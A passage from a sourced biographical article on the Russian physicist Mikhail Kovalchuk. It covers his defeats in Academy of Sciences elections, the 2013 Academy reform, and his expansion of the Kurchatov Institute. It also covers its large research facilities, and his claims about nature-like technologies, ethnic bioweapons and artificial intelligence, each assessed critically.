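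Kovalchuk's scientific record alone does not easily explain his defeat either. Staley and colleagues pointed out that the Academy's rules reserve membership for scientists who have made groundbreaking discoveries, rather than administrators. His respectable but specialised research could certainly have failed that test, but the Academy did not apply it consistently. Latynina (2013), in *The Decay of the Academy of Sciences*, a hostile newspaper column, quoted the charter's demand for scholars who have "enriched science with works of major scientific importance" and observed that Viktor Ishayev, a politician who had governed the Khabarovsk region, became a full member in 2008, the same year the general meeting rejected Kovalchuk.

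The Academy's presidency probably mattered more. Stanovaya, a political scientist, wrote that the Kremlin wanted Kovalchuk to replace Yury Osipov, who had led the Academy since the end of the Soviet Union. She gave no source, but the American diplomats had already treated Kovalchuk and Grigoriev as rivals for Osipov's job. Kovalchuk believed that voters were trying to stop him from getting it, though he did not tell Vandenko whether he had wanted it. Members who had just fought off a supervising council had an obvious reason not to give a government ally the rank he needed to become their vice-president, and perhaps their president.

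### Losing the Institute of Crystallography

Kovalchuk had run the Institute of Crystallography for 15 years when his reappointment came up in 2013. He told Vandenko that members of the Academy voted against him twice, even though a commission of its Presidium had just rated the institute among the Academy's best. (The published interview inserts "[Kurchatov]" before "Institute" at this point. This must be an editor's slip, because the Kurchatov Institute did not belong to the Academy and he was answering a question about the Institute of Crystallography.)

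It is less clear who cast these votes, because Staley and colleagues, Latynina (2013) and Vandenko do not name the voting body or give a count. In Siberia, according to a Presidium resolution of 21 May 2013, the regional division proposed institute directors and the Presidium confirmed them. If Kovalchuk's institute followed a similar procedure, he may have lost in two different bodies. The reported dates are consistent with this. Staley and colleagues put his defeat in May, while Latynina's *Reforms Spell the End for Russian Sciences* puts a refusal two weeks before the government announced its reform, which would be mid-June. However, each of these two accounts mentions only one defeat.

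Kovalchuk called the result a continuation of the campaign against him and asked where the logic was. If the commission did rate the institute that highly, poor management is an unlikely reason for the result. A more likely one is his other job at the Kurchatov Institute, which was taking over other physics institutes, including the Academy's own at Gatchina. Latynina accused the Kurchatov Institute of absorbing enormous sums without producing more papers or better salaries, though she gave no publication figures. She reported that on the day the government announced 7 billion rubles for one newly acquired institute, its scientists learned that there was no money for research trips abroad.

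In December 2012 the Kurchatov Institute had also proposed a partnership with 14 other physics institutes, which together employed more than 5,000 people, to build and share large research machines. All the institutes eventually signed, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Approves Physics Institute Merger* (2013), but some of their staff feared that the partnership would be equal only on paper and that most of the money would go to Kurchatov. Some academicians who respected Kovalchuk's work in crystallography may still have voted against him because they didn't want one man to run both an Academy institute and the Academy's most aggressive competitor. This is an inference, since neither Latynina nor Staley and colleagues quote anyone who voted against him.

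### What the reform law did

In May 2013 the general meeting elected a new president, the plasma physicist Vladimir Fortov, with 766 of 1,313 votes, according to RIA Novosti's *Vladimir Fortov Elected Head of Russian Academy of Sciences*. Fortov wanted to reform the Academy himself, but on 27 June the government announced its own bill without consulting him.

Livanov, now the minister, set out the bill's terms that day. The mathematician A. N. Parshin (2013) reprinted them in *Российская Академия наук. Хроника протеста*, a collection of protest documents. The bill would abolish the Academy and the separate academies of medicine and agriculture, and set up a new academy, a society of scholars with no institutes or property to manage. A federal agency would run the institutes and appoint their directors, taking the new academy's proposals into account. Livanov promised that nothing would change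 for the people working in the institutes.

Scientists protested across the country, and on 2 July the science committee of the State Duma recommended rejecting the bill, but the Duma passed it on first reading the next day. Fortov met Putin that same day and asked him to postpone the bill for a year but, by Stanovaya's account, found him irritated and unwilling. The government did make some concessions. The Academy would survive as a federal institution, and its general meeting would still approve its charter.

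The final law, no. 253-FZ of 27 September 2013, merged the three academies and transferred their institutes to a new Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations. The agency took over 436 institutes, 45,000 research staff and a budget of 60 billion rubles from the Academy of Sciences alone, according to Scientific American's *Vote Seals the Fate of the Russian Academy of Sciences*. It also gained a say in choosing directors. Stone (2013) reported in *A Painful Cure for Ailing Academy* that Putin had talked of letting Fortov head the agency but gave the job to Mikhail Kotyukov, a 36-year-old deputy finance minister. The Academy kept its members, its elections and its advisory role, and so became much the kind of body Livanov had threatened it with in 2007.

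### Was Kovalchuk behind it?

The most direct evidence of Kovalchuk's involvement comes from Stanovaya, who wrote that unnamed sources "conjectured" that he, not Livanov, was the bill's real author. She suggested that Andrei Fursenko, the former science minister and by then an aide to Putin, might have been his ally. Neither she nor her sources pointed to a draft, a meeting or a letter connecting Kovalchuk with the bill. Mikhail Gelfand, a biologist at one of the Academy's institutes, told Staley and colleagues that he also linked the reform to the Academy's treatment of Kovalchuk.

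Latynina went furthest, calling the law a personal vendetta by Putin on Kovalchuk's behalf. Her evidence was the timing and her claim that the law made every corresponding member a full member, which would have given Kovalchuk the rank that the general meeting had refused him. The government had proposed abolishing the distinction between the two ranks, but it dropped the idea by early July, more than two months before her column appeared, according to Physics Today's *Russian Academy of Sciences gets reorganization reprieve* (2013). The original proposal would also have applied to all of the Academy's roughly 750 corresponding members, which would have made it a strange way to reward one man.

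On 24 June, three days before the government announced its bill, Kovalchuk and Osipov, the Academy's former president, signed a letter asking Putin to give the partnership of 15 physics institutes a formal legal status. Putin told the government to do so by 1 September. Fortov opposed the merger, which would cost the Academy a small part of its funding, and said that the Academy did not want to create new structures. Kovalchuk therefore had access to the president and was lobbying him to reorganise Russian physics in the week the reform appeared. But the letter concerned only 15 institutes, while the law affected several hundred, and as The Moscow Times describes it, the letter did not ask for the Academy's abolition or for a federal agency.

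Others explained the reform differently. Fursenko said that the Academy had never given him a concrete proposal for reform while he was minister, and that the government therefore had to impose one. Andrey Kolesnikov, a Kommersant journalist whom Stanovaya quotes, thought that Fortov's candidacy had surprised Putin and that improprieties in the Academy's presidential election were one reason for the bill. Another possible motive was the Academy's property, which Stone put at an estimated 10 billion dollars. An opponent of the reform quoted by The Moscow Times (2013) thought there were several motives, including revenge, but did not say whose. Fortov, who had more cause than most to blame Kovalchuk, told Staley and colleagues that the situation was "a lot more complicated" than retaliation.

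The plan's history is the best argument against the revenge theory. Livanov had described its main feature, government control of the institutes, in spring 2007, a year before the general meeting rejected Kovalchuk and six years before he lost his directorship, so these defeats cannot have inspired it. They may have made Putin readier to act on it, and Kovalchuk may have encouraged him, but nobody has produced evidence of either. Kovalchuk's office did not answer Bloomberg's questions in January 2014, and Putin's spokesman declined to comment. In the long interview with Vandenko, Kovalchuk complained about both defeats but did not mention the law.

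### Still a corresponding member

Because of the reform, Kovalchuk and everyone else also lost a chance of promotion that year. The Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences cancelled the December general meeting and the membership elections planned for 2013 in a resolution passed on 8 October, *Об отмене проведения Общего собрания Российской академии наук в декабре 2013 г* (2013).

Press coverage of the Academy's October 2016 elections reported that Kovalchuk had not stood for a place as academician in nanotechnology, although others had strongly urged him to. His later rank is consistent with that report, but also with another defeat, and only the list of candidates could show whether he stood. He was still a corresponding member in March 2017, when he approved the rules for electing a director of the Crystallography and Photonics centre. He chaired the centre's scientific council, and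 the centre by then included his old institute. Math-Net.Ru still listed him as a corresponding member in 2026.

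## President of the Kurchatov Institute: expansion, ideas and honours, 2010–2026

Kovalchuk's post at the Kurchatov Institute did not depend on votes in the Academy. He was director of the National Research Centre from 31 December 2010 until 7 December 2015, when Putin made him its president by decree. According to Particle.news' *Putin Reappoints Kovalchuk to Lead Kurchatov Institute*, a later decree reappointed him for five years from 31 December 2025. He will be 84 when that term ends.

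### President and director

Under the centre's charter, as the government amended it in March 2026, the director is the chief executive, who signs on its behalf, manages its money, hires its staff and is legally responsible for its work. The government appoints the director for up to five years and may renew the appointment twice. Russia's president appoints the centre's president, also for five years, and the charter sets no limit on reappointments.

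The post of president is less ceremonial than its formal duties suggest. Those duties are to lead the centre's science, represent it and chair its meetings. The president also chairs the 15-member supervisory council and its five-member bureau, which meets at least once a month. The director needs the bureau's agreement to divide up the budget, change the centre's structure, or appoint deputies and the heads of member institutes. The president nominates the director and reports to Russia's president at least once a year. When he leaves, he becomes honorary president for life, with a seat on both bodies, unless he lost the post through misconduct.

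The current director is Yulia Dyakova, whom the government appointed for five years in January 2025. She previously worked at the Institute of Crystallography and wrote both her dissertations in crystallography and crystal physics, according to her former university, MEPhI (2025). She moved to the Kurchatov Institute in 2017 as deputy head of its NBICS complex. Kovalchuk now runs the centre with a specialist from his own field and former institute. Under the charter, nominating the director was his responsibility.

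### From three institutes to more than 30

The centre began with three outside institutes, and by 2016 it employed more than 12,000 people. In September 2026 Kovalchuk said that more than 30 institutes were "under the roof" of the centre (Popov, 2026, *Ковальчук рассказал, как разные институты оказались под крышей "Курчатовского"*).

Most of this growth came after he became president. In July 2011 the government drew up a list of the organisations that the centre controls on the state's behalf. By early 2025 it had amended the list 13 times, 12 of them in 2016 or later. The additions included Prometey, a St Petersburg institute for structural materials, in 2016, and VIAM, which develops materials for aircraft, in 2022, as well as institutes for chemical reagents, industrial micro-organisms and molecular genetics. Amendments to the centre's charter in March 2026 also added at least 25 permitted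 activities, including breeding microbes, making medicines, running car parks and selling souvenirs with the centre's logo.

The Institute of Crystallography also became part of the Kurchatov Institute, in two steps. In 2016 it became the core of a new Academy centre called Crystallography and Photonics. Kovalchuk and the academician Vladislav Panchenko initiated the centre, according to slides by its director, Olga Alekseeva. The government later merged the centre into the Kurchatov Institute. By March 2025 the centre's shared laboratory was operating under a new name as part of the "Kurchatov complex of crystallography and photonics", according to the laboratory's statute. The merger placed the Institute of Crystallography under Kovalchuk, whom members of the Academy had refused to let continue as its director in 2013.

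Kovalchuk describes the whole expansion as a rescue. In the 2026 documentary, he said people complained that he was raking everything in, but these institutes had almost disappeared and were competing with one another for money to survive. He called it an "absolute fact" that they saved a national asset once they acted together.

Kovalchuk has a case for bringing some of these institutes into the centre. In *Распоряжение от 13 апреля 2026 г. № 827-р* (2026), the Russian government transferred a St Petersburg institute for laser optics to the centre and removed the institute from the list of state enterprises due for privatisation in 2026–2028. The high energy physics institute at Protvino, near Moscow, has also gained a new purpose. Kovalchuk expected to open Russia's first ion therapy centre there in late 2026 or early 2027, and by his count there were 13 others in the world. An ion beam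 releases most of its energy just before it stops, at a depth that operators set by choosing its speed, so doctors can treat a tumour close to a vital organ.

The Institute of Crystallography does not fit the story of a rescue, because Kovalchuk himself said that in 2013 the Academy rated it among its best institutes. The complaints that year about travel money and an unequal partnership also showed that people inside the institutes did not always feel rescued. Nobody can say how the 30 institutes would have fared alone. But an institute can survive in this arrangement and still lose the power to choose its own research, and Kovalchuk did not address that complaint in his reply to his critics.

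### The large machines

His strongest argument for a single centre is that no ordinary institute can build or run a mega-science facility, a very large research machine shared by many users. Putin committed state money to such machines with a decree of 25 July 2019 on synchrotron and neutron research, which led to a federal programme running to 2030 and beyond. In August 2026 Kovalchuk discussed each of the projects in *Михаил Ковальчук*, an interview with RIA Novosti's Sychev and Solntseva (2026).

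| Facility | Place | What it is | Status in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISI-Kurchatov | Moscow | Second-generation synchrotron, opened in 1999 | Running |
| PIK | Gatchina | Research reactor designed for 100 megawatts | Started up; full commissioning promised for the end of 2026 |
| SKIF | Near Novosibirsk | Fourth-generation synchrotron | Built; launch "soon" as of August |
| SILA | Protvino | Fourth-generation synchrotron and X-ray laser | In development |
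| New KISI-Kurchatov | Moscow | Synchrotron to replace the present one | In development |
| RIF | Russky Island, near Vladivostok | Synchrotron | In development |
| Zelenograd | Moscow | Synchrotron left unfinished in Soviet times | Under reconstruction |

PIK has the longest history. Soviet engineers began building it in the 1970s, and it first sustained a chain reaction in 2011. In February 2021 Putin gave the order by video link to start raising its power. A research reactor is useful for its neutrons, which the surrounding water slows until their wavelength is suitable for studying atoms. A neutron's wavelength in ångströms is 0.286/√E, where E is its energy in electronvolts. At room temperature E is about 0.025, which gives a wavelength of 1.8 ångströms, close to the spacing of atoms in a solid.

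The reactor's supply of neutrons is proportional to its power, so an experiment that takes one day at the full 100 megawatts takes ten at 10 megawatts, and many experiments with small samples are not worth attempting at the lower power. In February 2026 Kovalchuk promised to commission the reactor at the end of the year with 20 experimental stations, according to www1.ru's *Two Mega-Installations of the Future to be Launched by Kurchatov Institute* (2026).

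A fourth-generation synchrotron improves on older rings by keeping its electrons in a much thinner and more parallel beam. Physicists measure this by the emittance, roughly the beam's width multiplied by its spread in angle. Electrons radiate at random moments as they go round a bend, and each loss of energy knocks them slightly off course. Many gentle bends disturb them less than a few sharp ones, and the smallest achievable emittance follows the rule

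ε ∝ γ²/N³

where γ is again the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest and N is the number of bending magnets. Doubling the number of magnets at the same energy cuts the emittance to an eighth, and the X-rays become correspondingly brighter.

SKIF will be the first such ring in Russia. Its builders first planned to start it in 2024, then at the end of 2025. Kovalchuk said in February that Putin would probably inaugurate it in August or September, and in mid-August he told RIA Novosti that it was built and would start soon. www1.ru's headline credits the launch to the Kurchatov Institute, but SKIF began as a project of the Boreskov Institute of Catalysis in Novosibirsk. www1.ru also calls it the most powerful fourth-generation source in the world, which is hard to accept because the ring at Grenoble has run at twice its electron energy since 2020.

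SILA is more ambitious and further off. The name, which means "strength", combines the Russian words for synchrotron and laser. Both machines need electrons of several gigaelectronvolts, so one accelerator can in principle supply both. *Годовой отчёт за 2024 год*, the annual report of the Kurchatov complex for synchrotron and neutron research, presents SILA, which is still a design, as superior to every existing or planned source abroad.

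Kovalchuk told RIA Novosti that Russia had recovered all the skills needed for such projects and now made everything important itself, apart from a few components. In September he went further in an interview with Nedyuk and Prikhoda (2026) for *Izvestia*, headlined with his prediction that Russia would have the best research infrastructure in the world. The prediction may come true for neutrons if PIK reaches full power, but there is much less evidence to support it for X-rays. In August 2026, as he said himself, the only dedicated synchrotron source operating in the former Soviet Union was the Moscow ring he had helped finish in the 1990s.

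### Nature-like technologies

Kovalchuk wants to use these machines to copy living systems, as well as for crystallography. He argues that living nature runs on sunlight and reuses its materials, since one organism's waste is another's food, while industry since the steam engine has taken fuel and ore out of that cycle and returned heat and rubbish. He expects resources to run short as more countries industrialise, and states to fight over them. In his view, saving energy within the present system only postpones this, so engineers should build technology that works as organisms do and fits back into the cycle.

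Putin took up Kovalchuk's phrase "nature-like technologies" in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 28 September 2015. He said that limits on emissions might ease the climate problem for a time but would not solve it, and that the world needed such technologies to restore the balance between the biosphere and industry. He proposed a special forum on the subject under UN auspices. In November 2023 he signed a decree making the development of these technologies state policy in Russia.

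The brain is the best example for Kovalchuk's argument. It runs on about 20 watts, while the largest supercomputers need tens of megawatts, about a million times as much. Photosynthesis is a much weaker example. A square metre of ground in central Russia receives roughly 1,000 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year. A crop that stores 1 per cent of it, which is a good result, captures 10 kilowatt-hours, while a 20 per cent efficient solar panel delivers 200. Kovalchuk could fairly answer that a plant builds and repairs itself and then rots, whereas a panel has to be manufactured and later scrapped. But then the choice between them depends on an audit of each technology over its whole life, and its resemblance to nature is irrelevant.

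### The warnings of 2015

Two days after Putin's UN speech, Kovalchuk addressed the Federation Council, the upper house of the Russian parliament, and described the dangers of the same technologies. He claimed that scientists could design an artificial cell to harm only one ethnic group. He also claimed that it had become technically possible to breed a new human subspecies, the "servant human", with limited self-awareness, controlled reproduction and a diet of cheap genetically modified food. Both claims drew wide attention.

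In 2004, before Kovalchuk raised the fear of ethnic weapons, the British Medical Association had warned that they might become feasible. The main scientific objection, from population genetics, is that genetic variants carried by everyone in one ethnic group and by nobody outside it are extremely rare. Richard Lewontin calculated in 1972 that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations, and later work has broadly confirmed the figure.

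Suppose a weapon recognised a genetic variant carried by 90 per cent of a target group of 10 million people and by 10 per cent of the 100 million living around them. It would strike 9 million people in the group and 10 million outside it. The best reply open to Kovalchuk is that many variants taken together do identify a person's ancestry quite reliably, as A. W. F. Edwards pointed out in 2003. But a laboratory can combine hundreds of readings on a computer, while a cell would have to do so by itself, inside the body, to identify a target, and nobody has shown how to build such a cell.

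Biologists are even further from being able to create the servant human. In April 2015 Junjiu Huang's group in Guangzhou had published the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos. They tried to change one well-understood gene in 86 embryos, and only a few had the intended replacement. No single gene controls self-awareness or obedience. Any inherited part of these traits is spread over a great many variants with tiny effects, most of them unknown, and a breeder would wait some 20 years for each generation. Kovalchuk also warned, with better reason, that biology can serve military ends as well as medical ones, but people did not remember that part.

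### Computers and artificial intelligence

In 2026 Kovalchuk extended the argument about energy to artificial intelligence (AI). He told Sychev and Solntseva that AI shows how wrongly computers are built. He compared computers to the incandescent bulbs that used to light lifts and left passengers dripping with sweat. These bulbs turn about 5 per cent of their electricity into visible light and the rest into heat. He had criticised silicon computers on similar grounds ten years earlier, when speaking to Vandenko.

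Kovalchuk's criticism of computer hardware has a sound engineering basis. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processor, and fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds of times as much energy as adding it to another. An AI model makes this worse because it has to move billions of stored numbers to produce each word. In the brain, the connections between nerve cells both hold and process information, and designers of "neuromorphic" chips try to do the same in silicon. Their work supports Kovalchuk's criticism, but it is far from proving that a machine must resemble a brain to think well.

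He was less careful in the documentary for his 80th birthday. He said he had come across notes somewhere that the IQ of AI was falling. His explanation was that clever people had invented AI, but mediocre programmers now worked on it and it reflected their level. He also said AI could do only what people had taught it and could "invent nothing new". Verpeta (2026) reported these remarks in *Президент "Курчатовского института" объяснил снижение уровня ИИ*. Kovalchuk did allow that AI was a unique tool for the mass of average tasks, and concluded that Russia should train creative people because progress depends on them alone.

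The explanation misunderstands how these systems work. Programmers write the procedure by which a model learns, but the model gets its abilities from data and practice, so the programmers' intelligence does not limit it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, though its programmers could not have. The claim about invention was also out of date. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method since 1969. Kovalchuk called his view a "hundred per cent" certainty but named no test on which AI's scores had dropped.

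### Other posts, honours and sanctions

Kovalchuk also became dean of physics at St Petersburg University, where he had studied, in 2011, and president of the Polytechnic Museum in Moscow in 2023. He has sat on the council of the Skolkovo Foundation, which runs a technology park near Moscow, according to his profile at the Russian International Affairs Council. The International Union of Crystallography's directory, *Crystallography around the world*, lists him as chair of the national committee for crystallography. When the presidential science council was reorganised in 2012, he gave up his post as secretary and joined its presidium. He also presented a second television series, *Picture of the World*, as Simonov (2026) noted in *Его картина мира*.

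The Academy gave him its Fedorov Prize, named after the Russian who worked out the 230 possible symmetries of crystals, and the state has awarded him several orders. On 4 August 2026 Putin made him a Hero of Labour "for special services in the development of national science", according to the decree quoted in *Путин присвоил звание Героя труда главе Курчатовского института Ковальчуку* (Gereikhanova, 2026).

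Kovalchuk's closeness to the state has led to sanctions abroad. GUR's *KOVALCHUK Mikhail Valentinovich*, an entry in a database kept by Ukrainian military intelligence, lists sanctions by the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the European Union. It also lists him as a member of the scientific and technical council of Russia's military-industrial commission. The European X-ray laser in Hamburg, which he had helped Russia to join, suspended its cooperation with Russian institutions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Kurchatov Institute's charter now provides for branches in Yalta and Sevastopol, in annexed Crimea, and since March 2026 for an office in Berlin to deal with international scientific organisations.
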